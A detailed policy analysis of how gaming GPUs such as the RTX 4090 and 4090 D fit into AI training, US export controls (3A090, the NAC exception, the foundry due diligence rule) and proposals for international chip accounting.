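Training a model from scratch on many cards is harder because the cards have to exchange intermediate results constantly. The amount they exchange depends on how developers divide the model.

The language model Llama 13B has 13 billion parameters in 40 layers. Training it on a text of 4,096 tokens takes about 6 × 13 billion × 4,096 operations, or 320 trillion. Eight RTX 4090s would need 0.24 seconds at their full speed for 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit accumulation.

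One method splits every layer across all eight cards. The cards then combine their results four times per layer, and in total each card sends about 11.7 gigabytes. At 32 gigabytes per second this takes 0.37 seconds, which is longer than the arithmetic takes. An H100 with NVLink could send the same amount in 0.03 seconds.

A second method, pipeline parallelism, gives each card a group of whole layers. A card passes its result to the next card, like a worker on an assembly line, and later passes a correction back. It sends only about 84 megabytes in total, which takes 3 milliseconds. Slow links are much less of a problem, but the later cards have nothing to do until the first results reach them. In a simple pipeline, the share of time lost is:

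Idle share = (cards − 1) ÷ (pieces of work + cards − 1)

Eight cards are idle 47% of the time when the work is split into eight pieces, but only 18% when it is split into 32 smaller ones.

*MEPipe*, a paper by Sun and colleagues at the 2025 EuroSys conference, uses this idea. Their program cuts each text into slices and sends them through the pipeline separately, which reduces idle time and the memory each card needs. They trained Llama 13B on a cluster of 64 RTX 4090s, with the cards running at 35% of their maximum speed. They calculated that the cluster was 2.5 times as cost-effective as one built from A100s, Nvidia's data-center accelerator before the H100. A shortage that raised the price of the RTX 4090, as happened in China in late 2023, would reduce that advantage.

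A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which is 260 billion tokens for this model and requires about 2 × 10²² operations. At 35% utilization, 64 RTX 4090s would take roughly 32 to 63 days. The shorter time assumes 35% of the card's 16-bit speed with 16-bit totals, and the longer time assumes 35% of its 16-bit speed with 32-bit totals.

The *Financial Times* was therefore right that slow links are a handicap, but gaming cards can still work in clusters. A university or a small company could train a medium-sized model on 64 converted cards in one or two months, and the factory in the 2024 report could have supplied those cards in less than a day.

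### Training a frontier model

A cluster of 64 RTX 4090s is too slow to train the largest models. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, on up to 16,384 H100s. At the speed measured for Llama 13B, the 64 RTX 4090s would need between 160 and 330 years to do the same amount of computation.

The factory's entire output for December 2023 would need between 2.6 and 5.2 years to train the model. That estimate assumes 4,000 cards would work together as efficiently as 64, which they almost certainly would not. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs about 6,500 gigabytes, so one copy would fill at least 270 RTX 4090s. Those cards would be spread over more than 30 servers, and the network between servers is often slower than the slots connecting cards within a server. With thousands of cards, breakdowns would also often interrupt the work, and Nvidia would not replace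 the broken cards.

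## The US export test: designed or marketed for data centers

The RTX 4090s that Chinese workshops rebuilt for servers became restricted in November 2023, when a new US export rule took effect. The rule requires exporters to classify each finished product, not the die inside it, by computing speed, performance density and intended market, so products made from the same die can have different legal status.

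The October 2022 version of the rule covered only fast chips that could also exchange data with other chips at very high speed. Gaming cards have much slower links, so the rule did not cover them. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded that some chips outside the limits were nearly as good as controlled chips for training AI models, and it dropped link speed from the test. That change would have brought many gaming cards under control if BIS had not written an exclusion for them.

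### The thresholds

The relevant entry in the US control list has the number 3A090. It has two tiers:

- **3A090.a** covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.
- **3A090.b** covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

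BIS describes the upper tier as covering the most powerful data-center chips. The lower tier covers weaker chips that a well-resourced buyer could still use to train large AI systems.

A note to the entry excludes chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800. A chip must be neither designed nor marketed for data centers, so one that Nvidia designed for gamers but advertised to cloud companies would not qualify for the exclusion.

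For exports to China, the thresholds and the exclusion combine as follows:

| Speed and density | Data-center product | Any other product |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Notification |
| TPP from 1,600 up to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Licence | Neither |
| Within 3A090.b | Notification | Neither |
| Below all the thresholds | Neither | Neither |

In 2023 BIS reviewed licence applications for China with a presumption of denial, so "licence" in practice meant a ban. Under "neither", the exporter still faces separate restrictions covering military buyers, blacklisted companies and supercomputers.

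### Why gaming chips have their own column

BIS says the exclusion is meant to ensure that the thresholds "do not increasingly control certain non-datacenter ICs" (integrated circuits). Gaming chips get faster with each generation, so a fixed limit would cover more of them over time. BIS also wrote that it had tried not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade" when it issued its first controls in 2022.

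Without the exclusion, the RTX 4070, a gaming card that cost $599 at launch, would have fallen into the upper tier, and selling one to a shop in China would have required the same kind of licence as selling an H100. Nvidia rates the card at 233 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives a TPP of about 1,860. Its die measures about 295 square millimetres, less than half the size of the AD102, so its performance density is about 6.3.

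The exclusion's own limit of 4,800 is also fixed. So far, only the top card in each of Nvidia's last two gaming generations, the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, has exceeded it, but a future mid-range card could too.

### The notification exception

BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for gaming cards above 4,800, under a heading about "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities". The exception also covers data-center chips in the lower tier.

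To use NAC for China, an exporter needs a written purchase order and has to notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to review the sale. If nobody objects, the exporter receives a confirmation number and can ship; otherwise, it cannot use the exception. NAC never covers sales to military users.

BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year and only about 200 extra licence applications, so it evidently meant most of these exports to use the exception. Its guidance, *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, makes the exception harder to use for gaming cards, because each notification can name only one final recipient and one end user, and BIS returns any that name more. This suits the sale of a few servers to one company much better than a shipment of gaming cards that shops will sell to thousands of people.

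The guidance also requires the TPP, the performance density and a datasheet or similar document showing whether the product is for data centers or consumers, so the evidence of a product's market is a document the seller wrote.

For Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and many other countries outside the group that includes China, the exporter can use the exception without notifying anyone. BIS gave this version its own name, Advanced Computing Authorized, in April 2024, according to the US government notice *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*.

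### Six AD102 products, four results

The next table applies the October 2023 test to the six AD102 products described earlier, for export to China.

| Product | Market | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | Notification |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming | 4,707 | 7.7 | Neither |
| RTX 6000 Ada | Workstations | 5,828 | 9.6 | Notification, or a licence if it counts as a data-center product |
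| L40 | Data centers | 2,896 | 4.8 | Notification |
| L40S | Data centers | 5,864 | 9.6 | Licence |
| L20 | Data centers | 1,912 | 3.14 | Neither |

The RTX 4090 has a total processing performance above 4,800, so the exclusion for chips not designed or marketed for data centers doesn't apply. The card falls in the upper control tier, but because it is a gaming card, exporters can use License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC).

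The RTX 4090 D also meets the upper tier's thresholds, with a TPP above 1,600 and a performance density above 5.92. It is exempt only because it is a gaming card with a TPP below 4,800. If Nvidia had put the same chip on a server board and advertised it to cloud companies, the company would have needed a licence to export it.

The RTX 6000 Ada is the hardest to classify. Nvidia sells it for workstations, which suggests that the notification requirement applies. But Lenovo offers it for servers, and the rule does not specify whether a server maker's marketing counts or only Nvidia's.

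The L40 falls into the lower tier because its datasheet lists an unusually low speed. With StorageReview's figure, it would have a TPP of 5,792 and need a licence. The rule supports using the datasheet figure because it treats a chip's speed as the highest value its manufacturer claims.

**The L40S** is in the upper tier because of its higher datasheet speed. As a data-center product it can't use NAC.

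**The L20** misses the lower tier by very little. A data-center product with this die escapes all the limits only if its performance density is below 3.2. For a die of 608.5 square millimetres, that means a TPP below:

3.2 × 608.5 = about 1,947

Nvidia set the total processing performance (TPP) of the L20, a data-center card, at 1,912, which is 98% of the export limit for a data-center card with that die. A gaming card with the same die can have a TPP of up to 4,800, about two and a half times as high.

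A foundry count of AD102 dies would therefore not show how many restricted chips existed. Of 100,000 dies, none would need a licence or a notification if Nvidia made them all into RTX 4090 Ds and L20s, but all would need a licence if it made them into L40Ss.

### Nvidia's two filings

The status of the RTX 4090 was confusing at first. On 17 October 2023, the day the government announced the rule, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new licensing requirement applied to chips including the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. It said only that it might seek licences for customers, and didn't mention that an exporter might be able to ship the RTX 4090 after notifying the government.

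A week later, on 24 October, Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023) reported that the government had told the company the day before that part of the rule applied immediately instead of in November. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023), this part covered products with a TPP of 4,800 or more that were designed or marketed for data centers. Nvidia's new list contained the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, but no longer the RTX 4090 or the L40. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* said it was unclear whether the earlier date applied to those two.

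The test accounts for both omissions because neither card met both conditions. The RTX 4090 was fast enough but was a gaming card, while the L40 was a data-center card with a TPP of only 2,896 on its datasheet. The restrictions on them presumably started on 17 November with the rest of the rule. Sellers therefore had more than three weeks after the L40S was cut off to ship RTX 4090s to China, which fits the reports of a rush.

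The second filing is also modest evidence that the L40's TPP is below 5,792. If Nvidia had believed the card reached that figure, it should have listed the L40 with the L40S. But Nvidia may just have used the number it had already published.

### How Nvidia fitted the RTX 4090 D under the limit

At the RTX 4090's advertised clock speed, each enabled block of the AD102 adds about 41.3 to the TPP. Since the blocks come in pairs, Nvidia's options near the limit were:

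| Enabled blocks | TPP |
|---|---|
| 128 (RTX 4090) | 5,285 |
| 118 | 4,872 |
| 116 | 4,790 |
| 114 (RTX 4090 D) | 4,707 |

Nvidia could have enabled two more blocks and stayed just under 4,800. It chose 114, which left a margin of about 2%.

It could also have kept all 128 blocks and lowered the advertised clock speed by a little over 9%. But an owner can often raise a card's clock speed, whereas nobody can restore blocks whose fuses Nvidia has blown. (With the RTX 5090 D, Nvidia slowed the AI calculations instead.)

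The RTX 4090 D would reach the TPP limit of 4,800 at a clock speed of 2.57 GHz, only 2% above the advertised 2.52 GHz, and graphics cards often run faster than advertised when they are cool enough. The rule defines TPP as the theoretical maximum but assumes the manufacturer's highest claim is that maximum. Nvidia's advertised speed therefore matters more than how fast a card runs in a well-cooled server.

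### The case for looking at the seller

An exporter has to know a product's legal status before shipping it, when the seller has designed and advertised it but the buyer has not yet used it. A rule based on use would require someone to question every graphics card buyer in China, and the answers would be hard to check. BIS accepts this limit elsewhere in its own rule, where it does not expect exporters to obtain end-use statements from every computer user in China.

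Nvidia can't openly advertise the RTX 4090 D for servers without losing the card's export exemption. Its driver license forbids most data-center use, which helps it argue that GeForce cards are consumer products. The test therefore keeps some large, cautious buyers away from gaming cards, even though it involves no inspection of buyers.

US rules do not ignore use altogether. An exporter needs a licence for many products that 3A090 does not cover if it knows that they will go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a large hall. (There is a separate limit for 64-bit operations.) The RTX 4090 D's 14,592 cores can perform about 73.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so the number of cards needed is:

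200,000 ÷ 73.5 = about 2,720

An exporter who knew that a customer was putting 2,720 RTX 4090 Ds into one hall would therefore need a licence, although no single card would need one on its own. This applies only if the exporter knows, and a distributor who sells 50 cards to each of 60 resellers may not know that they all end up in the same building.

### The case against

The performance density limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, but the exclusion removes this safeguard for gaming products. An H100 has between 3 and 4 times the TPP of an RTX 4090 D, and Nvidia can sell any number of RTX 4090 Ds to China without a licence. Under the rules, a Chinese data center can buy the AD102 die in either the L20 or the RTX 4090 D, and the RTX 4090 D is much faster.

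Some data centers installed gaming cards, if the report of idle RTX 4090 Ds with 48 gigabytes of memory is right. The exclusion treats a product's market as fixed, but a workshop can adapt a gaming card for data centers by fitting a new board and fan.

It is unclear whether a card's legal status changes when a workshop rebuilds it for servers. An RTX 4090 "marketed for use in datacenters" would lose its eligibility for NAC, and the workshop may advertise the rebuilt card for that use, but the 2023 rule doesn't cover marketing by later owners. Its technical notes define TPP and performance density carefully, but not "designed", "marketed" or "datacenters". BIS was aware of this weakness when it published the rule, since it asked the public for help in making the phrase more specific.

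In-country transfers are another gap. BIS considers that handing a product to a repair shop, or even a warehouse, changes its end user. By that reasoning, sending a restricted RTX 4090 to a conversion workshop is a transfer that needs authorization. But the 2023 version of NAC authorized transfers within China without notification, as long as no military user or other prohibited buyer was involved. An official who reviewed the original export would not have been told about the later transfer.

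How much the exclusion weakens the export controls depends on how buyers use the cards. BIS was mainly worried about the training of very large models, for which gaming cards are poorly suited. But a performance limit of 4,800 per card does little to restrain a buyer who wants to run or fine-tune already trained models and can afford more cards. The exclusion therefore seems a sensible compromise if the aim is to slow frontier training, but not if it is to limit China's total AI capacity.

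BIS raised one alternative in 2023. It asked for designs that would let a small group of accelerators, up to 256 in its example, work together but limit communication with anything outside the group to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Chips with such a limit could be exempt whatever their market, because they would be of little use for training the largest models. This would regulate what the chips can do together, which is closer to the actual concern. But it would require new hardware, because BIS wanted a limit that owners could not easily remove.

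### What has changed since

The exclusion and NAC have survived several changes of policy, but other limits have grown up around them.

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed to stay under the TPP limits. The new requirement concerned memory and link speed. The *Financial Times* reported that Intel had told Chinese customers about a similar requirement for chips with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. The RTX 5090 D has a bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second, and its replacement, the RTX 5090 D V2, has 1,344. Nvidia may have chosen the lower figure to stay under the new limit, though the numbers alone don't prove it. If so, that would mean gaming cards were no longer guaranteed an exemption.

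Companies headquartered in China also face the controls when they buy abroad. In guidance from May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters still need a licence to sell them advanced chips unless an exception applies. This covers every destination outside the United States, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. NAC is one possible exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* extends it to such companies wherever they are. So a Chinese company that wants RTX 5090s for a server room in Malaysia needs a seller with either a licence or a cleared notification.

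#### The January 2026 rule

In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100 and the main subject of the debate, is below both limits.

The change affects how officials decide on licence applications, not which products need a licence, so the gaming exclusion and NAC stay as they were. Among the AD102 products, the L40S benefits most clearly, since it previously had little chance of approval. An exporter could also apply for a licence to sell the RTX 4090 or the RTX 5090, since both are far below the new limits.

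The conditions would be awkward for a gaming card. The exporter has to show that sales to China will not cause shortages for American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the product before export. The total computing power of the product shipped to China can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. Checking the last condition requires sales figures by product and country, which a foundry count doesn't include.

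#### The 25% tariff

The day after BIS announced the rule, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. Chips bound for China must enter the United States for testing, so the tariff lets the government collect a share of their value.

The tariff does depend on use. It exempts chips for American data centers, research, start-ups, repairs, the public sector and consumer applications outside data centers, among other uses. An importer claims an exemption by declaring the use to US customs, and has to keep records in case officials check later. Relying first on the importer's declaration may work reasonably well for an H200 in a large company's server, which stays in one place and has a known owner, but it would work badly for a gaming card that passes through a distributor and a shop.

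The consumer exemption makes no difference to current gaming cards. The tariff applies only to chips with a TPP above 14,000, more than twice that of the RTX 5090, and with memory bandwidth in narrow ranges that no gaming card reaches.

#### A bill that follows the same line

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to build location verification into controlled chips. In its original form, it defined those chips as the ones covered by 3A090 and related entries. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are in 3A090 even though they can use NAC, so these gaming cards would have needed location checks, just as H100s would. The RTX 4090 D would not have needed them, because the exclusion removes it from the entry. The requirement would have helped trace an RTX 4090 that went missing on its way to a gaming shop, but not an RTX 4090 D that Nvidia had sold legally and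 a workshop had then put into a server.

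## The US foundry rule: counting transistors instead of uses

The export test works on finished cards, but a foundry has to classify chips at an earlier stage, when it ships the wafers.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a separate rule for this stage, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lawyers usually call the foundry due diligence rule. It requires foundries to judge chips by manufacturing process and transistor count, and to report how many of certain chips they sell. This makes it the existing law closest to a foundry count. It applies to TSMC's factories in Taiwan because they depend on American equipment and software.

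### Why BIS chose transistors

BIS first gave foundries a transistor threshold in October 2023, in a warning sign called Red Flag 19. If a customer ordered a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, the foundry had to treat it as very likely to need an export licence and investigate before shipping. The H100, with 80 billion transistors and HBM, met both conditions. The AD102 has 76.3 billion transistors but uses GDDR, so it met only the first. Red Flag 19 did not cover any AD102 die, including those used in the L40S, which needs a licence for China.

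BIS also found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the export thresholds. Nvidia's AD104 die, for example, has 35.8 billion. Nvidia sells it in the RTX 4070 gaming card and in the L4, a small server card whose TPP of about 1,940 and performance density of about 6.6 put it in the upper control tier. Another gap BIS found is that a customer could order dies just under the transistor threshold and hire another company to package several of them together as a faster product.

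Foundries often could not check what customers told them. Contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and even with the file, the chip's speed is hard to work out. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates this weakness with TSMC-made chips that reached the Chinese company Huawei, and describes how Chinese firms can place orders through shell companies and other design firms.

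BIS therefore chose two measures that are easier to verify. The foundry always knows its own process node (the generation of manufacturing technology), and it can determine the transistor count of the finished package with the packaging company.

A transistor count is a poor measure of AI performance, however. The RTX 4090's die, the AD102, has almost as many transistors as the H100, but the card has only a third of the H100's TPP. The RTX 5090's die, the GB202, has more transistors than the H100, but the card has only 42% of the H100's TPP. Gaming dies use many of their transistors for ray tracing, video and display functions. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, about as many as the GB202.

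### The presumption

The rule covers logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with the three-dimensional transistors that all advanced chips now use. These include phone and laptop processors as well as GPUs.

A foundry or packaging company that wants to export such a chip, or transfer it within a country, must presume that the chip is in 3A090.a, the upper tier of the control list. Under Note 1 to that entry, the company must also presume that the chip is "designed or marketed for datacenters".

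The second presumption matters most for gaming GPUs. Without it, a foundry could use the exclusion for products outside the data-center market, or the NAC exception for faster gaming cards. Because of the presumption, a new customer gains nothing by telling TSMC that its GPU is for gamers. This is sensible, since a company trying to obtain AI chips illegally could easily make the same claim.

The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies. Nvidia and its distributors still classify finished cards by speed and market. BIS expected the new requirement to matter mainly when a foundry sends chips to the company that designed them or to a packaging company.

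### Three ways to overcome it

A foundry can overcome the presumption by relying on a trusted designer. BIS trusts two kinds:

- **Approved designers** are companies that US officials have vetted and put on a list. The original list has 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Apple and Sony.
- **Authorized designers** are companies that BIS has not yet vetted in this way. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of a group of mostly allied countries, and no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. They must also agree to give the foundry information that it passes on to BIS.

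The designer provides a datasheet or another attestation of the chip's TPP and performance density. If it indicates that the chip is outside 3A090.a, the foundry can rely on it.

For other designers, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The third way is to have an approved packaging company make the same attestation. BIS initially approved 24 such companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Amkor and Fabrinet.

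For packages without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for exports completed in 2029 or later. BIS gave no figure for 2028. It presumably meant the 35-billion limit to cover that year too, but under a literal reading the limit would fall back to 30 billion.

The note has another apparent drafting error. Under one paragraph, foundries are to presume that chips below these limits are in 3A090.a, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the reverse in its explanation. BIS reissued the entry in February 2025 to correct its licence table but left this wording unchanged.

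A foundry does not have to count transistors one by one. It can calculate:

Approximated transistor count = transistors the process can fit per square millimetre × die area

For a package with several advanced dies, the foundry adds up their transistor counts, which stops customers from avoiding the limit by using many small dies. But the sum covers only one package, so eight RTX 5090s in a server count as eight separate chips.

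This formula usually overestimates the transistor count, because no real design fills the whole die as densely as the process allows. At an illustrative density of 140 million transistors per square millimetre, it would give 85 billion for the AD102, which has 76.3 billion. For borderline cases, the foundry may instead estimate the count from the design file with standard software.

### Which gaming dies are under the limits

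The next table applies Red Flag 19 and the newer limits to several Nvidia dies, using their actual transistor counts. Only the H100 has HBM.

| Die | Example product | Transistors | Meets Red Flag 19 | Under 30 billion | Under 35 billion, no HBM (2027) | Under 40 billion, no HBM (2029) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100's die | H100 | 80 billion | Yes | No | No | No |
| GB202 | RTX 5090 | 92.2 billion | No | No | No | No |
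| AD102 | RTX 4090, L40 | 76.3 billion | No | No | No | No |
| AD103 | RTX 4080 | 45.9 billion | No | No | No | No |
| GB203 | RTX 5080 | 45.6 billion | No | No | No | No |
| AD104 | RTX 4070, L4 | 35.8 billion | No | No | No | Yes |
| GB205 | RTX 5070 | 31.1 billion | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The new limits cover the large gaming dies that Red Flag 19 missed, as well as gaming dies that would be unlikely to contribute much to AI. If an Israeli start-up designed a gaming GPU the size of the GB203, the foundry would have to treat it as a data-center AI chip until BIS approved the company or granted a licence.

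From 2029, whether the AD104 exceeds the limit depends on how the foundry counts transistors. Multiplying its area of about 295 square millimetres by 140 million transistors per square millimetre gives about 41 billion, just over the limit, while an estimate from the design file should give close to 35.8 billion. With the lower count, a die like this could be treated as outside 3A090.a even though the L4 made from it is in 3A090.a. The error would probably do little harm, since the L4 has about an eighth of the H100's TPP.

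These limits make little difference to Nvidia's own dies, because Nvidia is an approved designer and can use its own attestations instead.

### What Nvidia can attest about a shared die

An attestation is simple when a die has only one set of specifications, but AD102 dies can become products on either side of the 3A090.a threshold.

If Nvidia attested to the full die's TPP, about 5,945, the chip would be in 3A090.a. If it attested to the planned product's TPP, then oddly the data-center L40 and L20 would be outside 3A090.a, while the RTX 4090 D, a gaming card, would be inside it unless BIS also considered its market.

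Note 1 requires only the two performance figures. A GeForce datasheet would show that the RTX 4090 D was a gaming card, and BIS might accept that, but the note's wording does not make that certain.

Nvidia can probably avoid the problem. In January 2025, BIS limited the Advanced Compute Manufacturing licence exception to upper-tier chips from approved or authorized designers. The exception lets a foundry send these chips to private companies outside China and the other embargoed countries for development, production or storage. TSMC could therefore send AD102 wafers to a packaging company in Taiwan without a licence, even if it treated every die as a restricted AI chip. Neither company would need to know whether the dies would become RTX 4090s or L40Ss.

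### What the foundries report

The rule gives BIS a partial count of the chips foundries make. Every quarter, a foundry must report to BIS the upper-tier chips it makes for authorized designers, including those it only presumes to be in that tier. The report includes the designer's name and contact details, the product names, any model numbers the foundry knows, and the quantity sold. The first reports were due at the end of May 2025.

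The foundry also has to complete a questionnaire about the designer, covering whether the company has a website, whether it has ordered more chips than a firm of its size should need, and whether its stated end use fits its business. These questions could help expose a shell company, but they would reveal much less about a real gaming company whose cards later end up in AI servers.

Approved designers are exempt from the quarterly reports, so TSMC does not have to report how many AD102 or GB202 dies it makes for Nvidia. The same exemption covers the dies that AMD and Intel use in both gaming and server cards. Moore Threads, which also has a shared die, cannot become an approved or authorized designer because it is headquartered in China. The reports therefore leave out all the shared dies described so far.

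The next table compares what BIS learns from the quarterly reports with what it would learn if it extended them to Nvidia.

| Question | Authorized designers now | Nvidia now | Nvidia, if BIS extended the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many upper-tier chips did the foundry sell to the designer? | Reported | Not reported | Reported |
| Which products are associated with the design? | Reported | Not reported | Reported |
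| How many dies went into each product? | Clear only if the design has one product | Not reported | Unclear for a shared die |
| Who bought the finished products? | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| How many ran AI? | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

BIS has said it may impose reporting requirements on an approved designer that raises security concerns. But a report on the AD102 might list six products next to a single quantity, which would leave BIS with as wide a range as the inspector had in the earlier example.

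BIS does get some figures of that kind when companies apply for export licences. Under the January 2026 policy for chips such as the H200, an applicant must state how many units of the product have shipped in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). A figure for the L40S would exclude RTX 4090s, but Nvidia has to provide one only if it applies for a licence to export the L40S.

The exemption for approved designers is reasonable given BIS's goal. A shell company that orders AI chips for Huawei is a bigger risk at the foundry than Nvidia, which has a long record with export officials. But the exemption leaves BIS with the least foundry data on Nvidia, which sells the most AI chips.

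### Objections from the industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, asked for several changes in March 2025. Most of its objections concern chips that have little to do with AI.

It wanted BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, perhaps only if they had no HBM or equivalent capability. Such chips already qualify for the 30-billion-transistor route, but each one still needs an attestation. An exemption would save a lot of paperwork at little risk, particularly if it excluded chips meant to work together in one package.

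The association also wanted to exempt wafers that carry prototypes from several customers. If BIS insisted on a limit, the association suggested 600 unpackaged dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. Even 600 dies as capable as those in RTX 4090s would amount to only about 200 H100-equivalents. But a customer could place repeated orders, so BIS would also need to track the total.

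A more basic problem is timing. If a designer is neither approved nor authorized and another company will do the packaging, the foundry needs that company to attest to the contents of the finished package before the foundry ships the wafers. The package doesn't exist at that point, so, as the association pointed out, the packaging company could describe only the planned one. BIS could solve this by accepting a statement of the plan and requiring confirmation after packaging, when the company can at least count the transistors.

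The association also asked BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but keep the die's surface even during manufacture. BIS's technical note does not name dummy transistors, but it refers to "both active and passive" transistors, which suggests that BIS meant to count them. Counting them makes the total an even weaker guide to performance.

CSIS was more concerned about enforcement. In an analysis co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, it notes that foundries now have to collect and check customer information, and doubts that BIS has the capacity to enforce all of its new requirements. But the rule appears to have changed behaviour quickly. CSIS cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping chips for packaging at sites in China, even those owned by approved companies.

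### Changes in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally planned to make authorized status much harder to keep after 13 April 2026. Days before that deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply for approval and the bureau more time to process applications. After that date, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied, and only for 180 days after applying. For an application made on the last day of 2026, that period ends in late June 2027.

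The change also delays a loss of data. Foundries stop reporting on a designer once BIS approves it, so the quarterly count will cover fewer companies as the approved list grows. BIS estimated that the extension would add about 20 approved designers.

The foundry rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued the same week in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule created a worldwide licence requirement for upper-tier chips, and the foundry rule applied it to chips for which a foundry could not overcome the presumption. BIS later announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the basis for the foundry requirement looked uncertain.

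A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry controls. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), foundries and packaging companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. The law firm expects immediate disruption for unapproved designers in countries such as Israel, which cannot qualify for authorized status.

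*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the changes for foundries and packaging companies as a tightening of existing controls. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (the news site The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that BIS also changed the presumptions for some designers, so parts of the 2025 wording may no longer apply. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could revise the rule again.

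The same November rule also controls chips based on how buyers use them. Exporters need a licence if they know that covered chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s or 1,790 RTX 5090s. If a data center won't provide customer information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

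This control tracks AI use much more closely than a transistor count does, because it depends on who receives the computing power. It also applies after a sale, so a data center may need permission if it later starts serving a Chinese company. But it covers only products in 3A090 and related entries, which leaves out the RTX 4090 D.

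## How proposals for international chip accounting treat gaming GPUs

The US foundry rule gives one government a partial count of AI chips. Several researchers want governments to count chips jointly, so that countries that distrust each other could agree to limit AI development and check each other's compliance. Training the most powerful models takes thousands of chips, so a country that had accounted for nearly all of its chips would have few left for a secret project.

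Governments would first have to agree on what an AI chip is. The main proposals define the term differently, and the differences matter most for gaming GPUs.

### Where the proposals draw the line

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way for governments to check how companies train large models. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network in its memory, and inspectors would compare the snapshots with the owner's training records. The scheme covers specialized accelerators with fast links to other chips but excludes gaming cards with slower links, such as the RTX 4090. Shavit argues that using hardware to enforce rules on small-scale AI would mean policing people's own computers, which he considers ethically unacceptable.

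Shavit admits that inspectors could not reliably detect a forbidden training run small enough to fit on gaming cards and older accelerators that nobody monitors.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) adapts the methods of nuclear inspectors to AI chips. Governments would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge chip specialized for AI. At foundries, instruments on the machines would record output, and inspectors would check purchases of materials and watch outgoing shipments. Baker describes this scheme to show that such accounting is possible, not to recommend it. He leaves open which chips to monitor, and notes that letting individuals own ordinary chips could create a loophole.

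In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) borrow their criteria for AI chips from the US export rules. Taken literally, those criteria count the RTX 4090 as an AI chip but not the RTX 4090 D. Yet Scher and Thiergart discuss gaming GPUs as a possible future problem. If people could pool enough of them to train a large model, as cryptocurrency miners do with their machines, verification would become much harder, and monitoring the cards would threaten privacy. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice a very large pool.

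The broadest definition of AI chips is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for MIRI, to be led by the United States and China. Its definition may include hardware designed for other purposes that buyers can effectively repurpose. Scher and colleagues see no "bright line" between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their treaty would regulate groups of chips by combined capacity.

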